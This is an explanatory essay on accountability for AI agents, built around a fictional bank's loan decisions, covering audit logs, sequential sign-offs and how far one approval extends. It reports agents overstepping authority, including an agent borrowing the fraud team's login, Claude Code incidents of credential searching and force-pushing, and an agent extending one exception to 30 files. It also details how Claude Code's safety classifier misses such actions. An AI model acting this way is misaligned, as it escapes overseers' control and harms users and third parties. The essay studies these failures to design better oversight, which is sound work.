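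Guda and colleagues report that the agents recorded their calls to other software without including the applicant's case number. An auditor who started from a refused applicant therefore could not reliably find the documents and checks behind the refusal. This is also a legal problem in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered.

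The company fixed this by requiring every call to include the case number. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the chain of calls from that number alone. But the tools its agents used had no place for a case number, so the company had to change and retest all of them, at greater cost than if they had been designed with one.

The record also needs the policy version, as a second failure shows. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but no one had yet signed off on the new policy, so the agents kept applying the old one. Internal auditors found the problem after the system's own monitoring missed it. If each record includes the policy version, a company can list every applicant who went through the unnecessary check.

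This account comes from the people who built the company's system, and the audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete the reconstructions were. Guda and colleagues note that their method works only if every call goes through the controlled route, because a script that contacts a tool directly leaves no trace in the log. A decision can also be wrong even if its record is complete.

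A case number links the entries but doesn't show who was acting for whom. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, would record the person who made the original request, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool used, the rules the system checked, and the authority shared by everyone in the chain. For example, if the coordinating agent may read files and send letters but the document reader may only read files, a task that passes through both carries only the authority to read files.

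Even a complete chain of agents has to end with a person or company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system, due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026, that links each agent to a verified person or company. The Ministry of Public Security holds the identities and the State Information Center holds the links to agents, so neither can name an agent's owner alone, but the state can by compelling both. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies involved in the system, concede that the registered owner may be a front for whoever is really responsible.

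### Reconstructing the source of an action afterwards

If the agents did not record where a figure came from, software can try to work it out. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes an agent's history, one of its actions and an auditor's question, such as which policy led the agent to cancel a flight or where it got the reservation number. The tool looks for the step where the answer first appears and the later steps that carried it forward.

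The tool uses three small language models and doesn't need access to the model that ran the agent. Each small model compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as a cancellation without the reservation number. The tool measures which parts of the history most affect the comparison and gives more weight to those related to the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the tool chooses that step. Otherwise, another language model picks from their top candidates.

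On 1,041 test questions about simulated agents, the tool found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models tested, found it 60.4% of the time. Both recovered the exact set of intermediate steps in only about 30% of cases. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

At that accuracy, the tool would name the wrong source in about 35 of every 100 disputed refusals. It could help an investigator decide where to look first, but the bank shouldn't rely on it alone to tell an applicant why it refused her. Liu and colleagues add that the tool traces evidence in the visible history. It doesn't show what caused the model to act or which individual is responsible. The bank would do better to have the document reader record "1,400 euros, March payslip, second line" at the time, which an auditor can check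 in seconds.

### Signing without reading

A good log can prove that the officer's key signed a particular letter at 10:12, but not that she understood the letter. Toraman observes that a device that signs a request without opening it produces the same evidence as one whose user read the request first. The signature also doesn't show that the screen described the action accurately, so if the agent's summary misled the officer, the log still records a genuine approval.

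Logging which documents she opens has the same weakness as timing her. The log can show that she skipped the payslip, but not that she read it carefully. Planted errors are a better test of whether she reads carefully.

### When the evidence belongs to a supplier

The bank must answer the applicant's complaint, but much of the evidence may be on other companies' computers. The bank might rent its agent from a software firm that uses another company's language model on a third company's servers. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot warns that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the system retrieved, or the thresholds it applied. The supplier may also update the model, so a system the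 bank tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

This resembles the SCHUFA case, where the lender could not explain a score that a credit agency had calculated. The agency knew its own method, but in a chain of AI suppliers, each may have only part of the explanation.

The EU's AI Act addresses part of this. As Guda and colleagues explain, developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess creditworthiness, must build them to record events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties apply from 2 December 2027. Six months is short for a loan dispute, since a bank that kept its logs only that long would have deleted April's records by the time the applicant complained in December.

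The bank can keep its own copy of the file, the agent's summary and the letter for as long as an applicant can bring a claim. It can't create the supplier's records, so its contract has to require the supplier to report the model version with every decision, announce changes and hand over logs on request. Even then, if the supplier has withdrawn the April model, the bank can't run the case again to see whether the agent would still have read 2,400 euros as 1,400.

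## What do several sign-offs in sequence add?

Before the fictional bank pays out a large loan, a credit officer signs and then a manager signs. The second signature takes the manager's time and keeps the applicant waiting. Its benefit to the bank depends mostly on whether the manager repeats the officer's check or certifies something different.

### Payments and medicine batches

Banks have long had a rule, called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, that the person who enters a transaction may not release it. One employee enters a payment of 50,000 euros to a builder, and the money stays in the account until a second employee releases it under her own login. The rule mainly guards against fraud, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to pay himself. It also catches typing errors if the second employee compares the payment with the builder's invoice.

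AI agents can weaken this rule without anyone noticing. If an agent enters the payment and an officer releases it, the log shows two users, but only one person has looked at the payment. If the same officer also gave the agent its instructions, she is both maker and checker, and could pay herself.

In the EU, a company may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person, an expert at the manufacturer or importer, has certified it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) covers batches made at several sites. For example, if one factory makes the tablets and another packs them, a Qualified Person at the first factory confirms that its steps followed the rules, and the one who certifies the finished batch can rely on that confirmation. The certifying Qualified Person may take full responsibility for every stage or share it with other Qualified Persons. If they share it, they must all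 formally agree to a document that sets out who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of any departure from the normal process.

The annex lists 21 points that the certifying Qualified Person must ensure, such as complete records and satisfactory test results, but she may delegate these tasks to trained people. She needs continuing assurance that her reliance on them is well founded. She must also record the certification in a register, so that investigators can quickly see who signed if the company has to recall the batch.

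The bank could follow either model for a mortgage of 180,000 euros:

| | Both signers make the same check | Each signer certifies something different |
|---|---|---|
| What they sign for | Both confirm that the loan is sound | The officer confirms the applicant's income, and the manager confirms that the loan fits the bank's policy and that she has authority to grant it |
| How many people look for a given error | Two | One |
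| Main weakness | Each may rely on the other | An error may fall outside both duties |
| What the record shows if the loan was a mistake | Two people approved it | Who certified the part that was wrong |

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose the agent wrongly recommends 100 loans and an officer working alone would catch 60 of them. A manager then makes the same check. If she is as good as the officer and their mistakes are unrelated, she catches 60% of the remaining 40, which is 24, bringing the total to 84.

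But the manager can see that the officer has approved the loan. If she copies that decision half the time, she catches only 12 of the remaining 40, and the total falls to 72.

The officer and the manager may also each be less careful, because the officer expects the manager to find anything she misses and the manager assumes that the officer has read the file. If this lowers each person's catch rate to 40%, the officer catches 40 of 100 errors and the manager catches 24 of the other 60. The total of 64 is hardly better than one officer working alone, and it takes twice the work.

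Two independent reviewers who each catch a share p of the errors together catch 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 60% when p is about 37%. If sharing the job pushes both of them below 37%, the bank would catch more errors with one officer who knows that nobody will check after her. Copying lowers the total further. If each reviewer catches 40% but the manager copies the officer's decision half the time, together they catch only 52% of the errors.

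A second reviewer can also block good loans. If each wrongly stops 1% of sound loans, two of them working independently stop almost 2%.

A second review also takes time that the officer could spend on another file. In a day, at 12 minutes per review, the bank's four officers can review 160 files once or 80 files twice. With one error in 20 files, the 160 files contain eight errors, and single reviews would catch 4.8 of them on average. The 80 files contain four errors, and double reviews would catch only 3.4, even if they were fully independent. A second review therefore makes sense mainly where a missed error would be unusually costly, as with a large mortgage.

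### What happens when two nurses check a medicine

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that this reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

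Where studies do find a benefit, it can be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking, a difference of about one error in 1,200 medicines. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double-checking caught more planted errors than single-checking in a simulation, but many still got through.

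One reason for these weak results is that the second check is rarely independent. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes how her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, but the nurses did one in only 1% of those cases. In 93%, they shared information during the check. For example, one nurse might name the drug and dose, and the other would look at the syringe and agree. The team found no link between these double-checks and fewer or less serious errors.

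Second checks were associated with fewer errors when they were optional. When the policy didn't require a second check, doses that nurses double-checked anyway had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses may have had more time when they chose to double-check, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference.

Westbrook's team then ran a randomised trial of independent checks. In simulated sessions, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and paired checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%, so the second check added about half the expected gain. Some of the shortfall may be due to errors that were hard for anyone to spot.

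Only experienced nurses benefited. Their detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Westbrook attributes this kind of decline to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

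She wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay, though other changes at the hospital could have hidden a small effect. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, in the trade publication PSQH, takes a more favourable view of the evidence and recommends using double-checks selectively.

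Two people can discuss an error without recognising it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have stopped at the double-check but that all reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses' check had included the incorrect step. A log would have shown only that two nurses had checked the medicine.

### Two people watching the same machine

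The nurses checked each other's work, but the bank's two signers check a machine's output. An experiment with flight simulators is closer to the signers' situation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 144 students completed four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 crews of two. A computer aid told them when to respond to events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right.

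On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews of two did no better than individuals on either measure. Neither requiring students to verify the aid's instructions nor showing the word "Verify" beside each one made a clear difference. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify them), but the explanation didn't help them notice the unannounced events.

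Skitka and her co-authors published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. The experiment has limits as a guide to the bank. The participants were students, and the second crew member also had to solve a stack of multiplication problems. The two crew members watched the same screen at the same time, whereas the bank's manager signs after the officer. With only 48 crews, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. But a busy manager who glances at the same screen as the officer is in a fairly similar position to the second crew member.

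### How extra guards can make a nuclear plant less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons in *How a System Backfires*.

Sagan's first reason is common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every component at once. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each additional engine could also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard might be working for the attackers. The second reason is social shirking, in which each guard does less because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because the extra protection makes them feel safe. The bank would be overcompensating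 if it doubled its lending limit because two people now sign every large loan.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the conclusion about shirking depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each additional guard reduces everybody's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If a group fails only when all its members fail independently, the two assumptions give these results:

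| Number of guards | Group effectiveness, Sagan's assumption | Group effectiveness, Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A second guard helps under both Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions. Under Sagan's, a third guard adds nothing and later ones do serious damage. Under Bunn's, effectiveness peaks at about five guards and then falls slowly, to about 85% with ten guards and 70% with 15, which is worse than with one guard. Bunn notes that no public data showed how strong these effects were, and he suggests measuring them in mock attacks. The bank could run a similar test more cheaply by planting errors in files signed by one person and in files signed by two.

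Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. Common-mode errors made the simulated system backfire. Shirking wasted resources and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. The simulation assumes these effects exist, so it shows how they could interact but not how strong they are among real guards.

### When every signer reads the same AI summary

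When every signer relies on the same AI summary, one mistake in it can mislead them all, which is called a common-mode error. Suppose an applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, but the agent reads the payslip as 4,200. The agent puts the wrong figure in its summary, calculates the repayments correctly from that figure, and recommends the loan. Because nothing in the summary looks odd, an officer and a manager who read only the summary will both approve the loan, even if they are careful and don't influence each other.

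Suppose that 75 of 100 wrong recommendations leave a trace in the summary, such as two figures that don't match, and that the other 25 leave none. Suppose also that each reader spots 80% of the visible errors. One reader then catches 60 of the 100, as before. A second catches 80% of the 15 visible errors that remain, for a total of 72, not 84. A third brings the total to about 74. Adding more readers can't raise the total above 75, because the other 25 errors can be found only in the original documents.

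The two signers' mistakes are no longer independent because they share a cause. To catch the other 25 errors, somebody has to open the payslip or ring the employer. The bank would therefore gain more if the manager started from the documents than if she read the summary a second time. If she also recorded her view before learning the officer's, she could not copy it. When they disagreed, they would have to discuss the case or pass it to a third person.

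### The problem of many hands

If two people approve a bad loan, the bank has two people to blame, but it may be harder to tell what either did wrong. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute in different ways to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Blaming only individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, regardless of how much each contributed.

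Thompson thinks we accept too many excuses from individuals, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it excuses everyone who could have taken her place, and then nobody is responsible. The excuse is especially weak at the bank, because either signer could have stopped the loan.

The bank's signers are more likely to plead ignorance. The manager says she thought the officer had checked the payslip, and the officer says she expected the manager to check it. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. When both had the same vague duty to "review the loan", it is hard to say whether either was negligent in relying on the other. If the officer had signed "I have compared the income with the payslip", she would have no such excuse, and the manager could reasonably have relied on her. American drug makers must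 likewise state what each electronic signature means.

Distinct duties also reduce shirking, since an officer who checks the payslip knows that nobody else will. They make signers less likely to share the same mistake if each works from different evidence. But they also mean that no second person checks the same item. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of all errors together catch 84%, so signers with separate duties must each catch 84% of the errors in their own area to do as well. If the alternative is two reviewers who rely on each other and together catch 64%, separate signers do better if each catches more than 64%.

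Errors can also be missed because no signer's duty covers them. Suppose the officer correctly certifies that the March payslip shows 4,200 euros, and the manager correctly certifies that the bank's policy allows the loan at that income and that she has authority to grant it. But the March payslip included an annual bonus, and the applicant can't afford the repayments. Neither signer had to ask whether March was a typical month. Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems that can arise when several people act: a responsibility void, in which none of them is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which at least some are responsible, but for different features of it.

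The EU's rules for medicines deal with this by having some people confirm particular steps and one person certify the finished batch. The bank could likewise have the manager certify that the loan as a whole is affordable, and give her the time and documents to do so.

Thompson's remedy is to make named people responsible for how the organisation works. At the bank, this would be someone whose job is to monitor the sign-offs and change them, or recommend changes, when they fail. If this overseer learned that officers were certifying incomes from the agent's summary and did nothing, she would share the blame for the next bad loan even though she never signed it. Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these qualities can conflict. The person who knows best which officers skip the payslip is probably a close colleague of theirs, and therefore less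 independent.

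## Does approval of one action cover later ones?

One signature can end up covering many loans. Suppose a freelance translator asks the fictional bank for 6,000 euros. The bank's rules call for three payslips, but she has none, so she sends 12 months of account statements. A credit officer reads them, calls her largest client, and accepts the statements as proof of income. The agent then writes in its working notes that the bank accepts account statements. Over the next four months, the agent accepts them in 30 more files.

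Nobody told the agent whether to do this. Whether the officer approved the 30 later cases depends on what her earlier approval covered.

### The narrow and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, an approval covers only the action on the screen. The officer accepted one applicant's statements for one loan, based on what she had read and a phone call, and she knew nothing about the next 30 applicants. This reading limits the damage when an approver is wrong, since a bad exception leads to only one bad loan. An auditor can also apply it mechanically by comparing what the officer signed with what the agent did.

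On the broad reading, someone who approves a goal, or the first case of its kind, also approves similar steps. Most delegation between people works like this. A manager who asks her assistant to arrange a trip to Lisbon would be annoyed by a call about every train ticket. Fairness also supports this reading, because the next translator could reasonably ask why the bank wants payslips from her when it didn't ask the first translator for them. Constant approval requests may also dull attention, as the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests.

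The broad reading sets no clear limit on what an approval covers, so somebody has to decide which later steps are similar enough to the approved one. If the approver hasn't done so, the agent decides in the middle of the task, when treating a step as approved is also the quickest way to finish.

Agents often go beyond what users have approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority users had granted in 19.2% of cases. That rate depends partly on how strongly the test situations encourage overstepping, so it is a poor estimate of how often agents do this at work.

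Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but pursue it through workarounds that exceed their authority for the original task. At the bank, an officer might ask the agent to confirm an applicant's income. If the tax database rejects the agent's login, the agent might use one that belongs to the fraud team. The officer approved the goal but not the use of that login, which she probably had no power to approve. Soto proposes requiring fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially, and having the surrounding system decide whether the new action is allowed, rather than an agent that is trying to finish the task.

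### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI has tried to get the benefits of broad approval while setting its limits in advance. In September 2025 it added a principle to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under this principle, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare to a consultant's scope of work, the model may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to.

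In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) accepted that confirming every step would often be impractical, and added that a scope that was too narrow could lead users to confirm everything out of habit. The user and the model therefore had to share an understanding of which subgoals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when the model had to stop and ask.

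In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to book everything for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the model sends back a plan with the missing details filled in: non-stop flights where possible, three nights, a total budget of 4,000 dollars, and all bookings made within 24 hours. The user can then approve several purchases at once. If the flights push the total to 4,200 dollars, the model needs the user's approval again, even if the extra spending seems to be in the user's interest.

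OpenAI wanted the scope recorded in fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform could enforce and audit it. Every scope needed a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the model would stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. If the model passed parts of the task to other agents, called sub-agents, they had to operate under the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. Without that rule, an agent with a budget of $4,000 could give $4,000 to each of three sub-agents.

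OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new versions, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), reports that users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Under the new version, the model also must not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, or treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

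This rule about predictions matters for the broad reading because it is easy to treat "she would say yes" as "she said yes". If Claude Code assumed approval at every permission prompt, it would be right 97% of the time, but it would also carry out the 3% of actions that users refuse, which asking would have prevented.

The Model Spec doesn't guarantee any of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target and says the company's production models don't yet fully reflect it. The article also lists respecting scopes of autonomy among the broader skills that trust will increasingly depend on, because explicit rules can't cover everything. A bank that wants a spending limit to hold should therefore build it into the payment system as well as the agent's instructions.

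### How Claude Code's classifier misreads consent

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier has to determine which actions a user's earlier messages cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article published before the company made this mode the default, describes rules close to the narrow reading. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who says "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) has not authorised the agent to delete a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and does not authorise any action.

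Anthropic adapted its examples from an internal log of incidents. In one, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's. In another, the agent got a login error and began searching files for other credentials, much like the bank's agent with the fraud team's login.

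The rules are looser where mistakes are easy to fix. Claude Code may edit files inside the user's project without a classifier check, because programmers can review the edits in the project's version history. Deletions on a shared server are not exempt from this check.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. An employee had refused each action, or somebody had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of the actions, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action.

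For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up the PR", or pull request, which is a set of code changes that a programmer proposes to colleagues. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the code and can erase other people's work. The classifier treated the cleanup request as permission for the force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic says of this mistake that "one approval isn't a pattern".

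With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the finding about consent rests on at most nine misses. The finding is still plausible, because a command that deletes a database looks much the same whoever runs it, and the command alone doesn't show whether the user wanted the database deleted.

Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block more harmless actions. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks when in doubt, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. But in a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, or roughly 850. The two stages together blocked 0.4%, or about 40. Anthropic also tried a version that was given the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed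 the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's input excludes what the agent writes about its own actions, because the agent could otherwise argue that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic found that including this text and the results from the agent's tools made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The bank could apply this to its officers' screens. When the agent relies on an earlier approval, the screen should show the approval itself, with its date and wording, and not only the agent's account of it.

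Delegating work to sub-agents can also extend a user's consent beyond what they approved. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still see that the main agent, not the user, chose it.

### Permission that users give in advance

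Users can avoid later prompts by writing an allow-rule, a standing approval for a class of commands. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission checks.

Many of these rules permit much more than they seem to. Only 5% of users had a rule that explicitly allowed any shell command, but another 43% had a rule such as "allow Python", which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. A user may think she is approving the small scripts she has seen so far, but the rule covers every script the agent might write.

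The bank would make the same mistake with a standing approval for "all loans where the applicant has documented her income". This condition limits the agent less than it appears to, because the agent decides what counts as documentation. Requiring "three payslips from the same employer" would leave the agent much less to decide.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run anything, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that lets it run a code formatter. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic is in effect overruling a standing approval that the user gave deliberately, because it thinks she probably approved more than she meant to.

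The figures complicate both readings. Users gave approvals so broad that they can hardly have pictured what they were allowing, but frequent prompts probably drove many of them to it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the restrictions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, frustrate users, and that some respond by switching to a mode with no enforced limits. A tool that asks for approval of every action may therefore lead users to turn the prompts off entirely. Programmers can make this choice on their own computers and may bear much of any resulting loss themselves. A bank can prevent its officers from writing such broad approval rules, but they could still click "approve" without looking.

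### Who is the approver when a classifier decides?

An approver has to be a person, but under auto mode it is a classifier that lets a step go ahead.

Codex also has a separate agent review the riskier actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the coding agent may work freely. The reviewing agent examined the other 720, approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted the user.

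One answer is that when the user switched the mode on, she approved in advance whatever the reviewing agent would allow, including the 713 actions. This is reasonable if she chose the mode and knows roughly what it lets through. It is less convincing for Claude Code users whose sessions now start in auto mode by default, because a user who sees a notice and carries on has shown only that she didn't object. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would soon start in auto mode too, so the same doubt will arise for people who don't write software.

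In a company, it may be more accurate to say that the administrator gave the approval. She can set one mode for everyone, as the health company Garner Health did for its 550 employees. If the company authorized her to make that choice, then she approved the class of actions, not an employee who never saw the setting.

Anthropic wrote the classifier's default rules, so it also helped decide which actions would go through. But it didn't know the user's project or the bank's lending policy, and it had no power to commit anyone's money. Designing the classifier therefore didn't make Anthropic the approver of each action. Its liability if the classifier fails is a separate question.

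The bank's records should show who or what made each decision. If the bank let a classifier release small loans, an accurate entry would read "allowed by the classifier, version 3, under the lending rule that the head of lending approved on 1 March". If the log instead reads "approved by A. Novak" because the agent was running under her login, it attributes to her a decision she never made.

Some actions can still go back to a person, because Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve a category called hard denies. By default, this category includes sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself, which clearly makes her the approver.

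### One exception and 30 more files

The agent at the bank had accepted account statements in 30 files because of one officer's decision. Suppose the head of lending discovers this and compares the 30 files with the translator's. She removes a file from the list as soon as it fails one of her tests.

| Test | What the officer approved | What the head of lending finds | Files left |
|---|---|---|---|
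| Kind of action | Statements as proof of income for a new loan | In 4 files, the agent used them to raise a credit card limit | 26 |
| Stakes | A loan of 6,000 euros | 5 loans were for between 20,000 and 90,000 euros | 21 |
| Evidence | 12 months of statements and a call to the client | 14 files held only three months of statements | 7 |
| Elapsed time | A decision under the lending rules then in force | 3 files came after the bank tightened its rules for the self-employed | 4 |
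| Foresight | One applicant's case | The officer didn't know that there would be others | 0 |

Even the count of seven after the third test is probably too high. The agent didn't phone any clients, so if the phone call was what convinced the officer, none of the 30 files had the kind of evidence she relied on.

The first four tests check whether a later case resembles the first. They help judge whether the agent's decisions were sound, and in the last four files they may well have been. The final test is whether the officer agreed to a class of cases at all. She did not, because the request on her screen covered one applicant. Four applicants may therefore have received loans that the bank would have been willing to make, without anyone with authority deciding to accept their evidence.

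Even if the credit officer had foreseen the other cases and wanted to include them, she would have lacked the authority to approve them all. The bank may let her make an exception for an applicant whose case she is reviewing, but a practice that covers 31 people is a lending policy, and the head of lending sets policy.

The bank's approval checks were all working but didn't catch the problem. Eleven of the 30 files were loans below 2,000 euros to existing customers, which went out under the bank's standing approval without an officer. The other 19 went to an officer, but her screen showed "income verified", so she approved them without learning that they depended on an exception. The request should have read "No payslips. Income taken from three months of account statements."

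Extending an exception also makes the bank's mistakes more likely to occur together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that account statements are a misleading guide to income for people like the translator. If the bank applies her exception to all 31 files, there is a 10% chance that all 31 loans are unsound. If officers instead judged each file separately, with an independent 10% chance of error on each, the average number of unsound loans would still be 3.1, but the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a thousand. In practice, extending the exception would probably lead to more unsound loans on average, because the officer made it for an unusually strong file.

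The broad reading is right that 30 separate requests would be a poor use of the officers' time. At 12 minutes each, they would take six hours, and by the 20th an officer might well be approving them by habit. When the second or third such file arrives, the agent could ask the head of lending for a rule. She might allow 12 months of statements, confirmed by a client, for loans of up to 10,000 euros until the end of the year. This would take one decision by the person with the authority to make it, and the bank would treat the next translator as it treated the first.

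Repeated approvals are a good reason to propose such a rule. If officers had accepted account statements in all ten earlier cases, the agent would have strong evidence that they would accept them in the 11th. But it would still be predicting their decision until someone adopted a rule that account statements are acceptable.

### When each kind of approval fits, and when it should end

Between a one-off approval and a standing approval lies an approved plan, which covers the listed steps of one task.

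| | One-off approval | Approved plan | Standing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | Actions that are unusual, serious or hard to undo | A task whose steps the approver can see beforehand | Frequent, similar actions that each risk little |
| At the bank | Accepting the translator's statements | Gathering the documents for one mortgage | Loans below 2,000 euros to existing customers |
| Who may give it | An officer with power over that action | An officer with power over every step | Whoever may set the lending rules |
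| Ends when | The action is done, its facts change, or a short period passes | The task is done, the budget or deadline runs out, or the agent needs a step that isn't listed | It reaches its date, its total or its error limit, or the agent or the rules change |

A one-off approval can go out of date within minutes because the same action may have different effects later. A programmer who agrees at 10:00 to discard her unsaved changes may by 11:00 have written 300 lines that she wants to keep. Anthropic's Claude Code classifier now checks the current state of a project before it allows a command that could discard such work. For the same reason, the bank makes a final check for new documents before it sends a letter.

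The risk with an approved plan comes when a step fails. Suppose an officer approves a plan to collect an applicant's tax return, ask her employer to confirm her salary, and calculate the repayments. The employer doesn't reply, and the agent proposes to ask her previous employer. The goal hasn't changed, but somebody new would learn that she is applying for a mortgage. This is a material change of the kind Soto describes, so the agent should go back to the officer. The agent can send her current employer a reminder without asking, since the officer has already approved contacting them to confirm her salary.

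A standing approval needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. If 60 applications a day fall under the bank's 2,000-euro rule and the average loan is 1,500 euros, the agent lends 90,000 euros a day, or 22.5 million euros in a working year, under one approval. A customer could also take out six loans of 1,900 euros and owe 11,400 euros without an officer reviewing any of them. A daily cap on lending would limit the first problem, and a cap on each customer's total borrowing would prevent the second.

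The approval should also end if the agent's work gets worse. The bank could have an officer re-decide a random 50 of these loans each month and suspend the approval if six or more turn out to be wrong. At the agent's usual error rate of 5%, that would happen by chance in only about 4% of months. If the error rate rose to 15%, it would happen in about 78% of months. The approval should end at once if the bank switches to a new version of the agent, because the head of lending based her decision on how the old version performed.

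A change of staff is less clear-cut. If the head of lending leaves, the rule she made can remain in force as the bank's rule, like its other policies. But somebody has to take it over, or nobody will be watching the totals. A fixed end date, perhaps a year away, means her successor has to review it.

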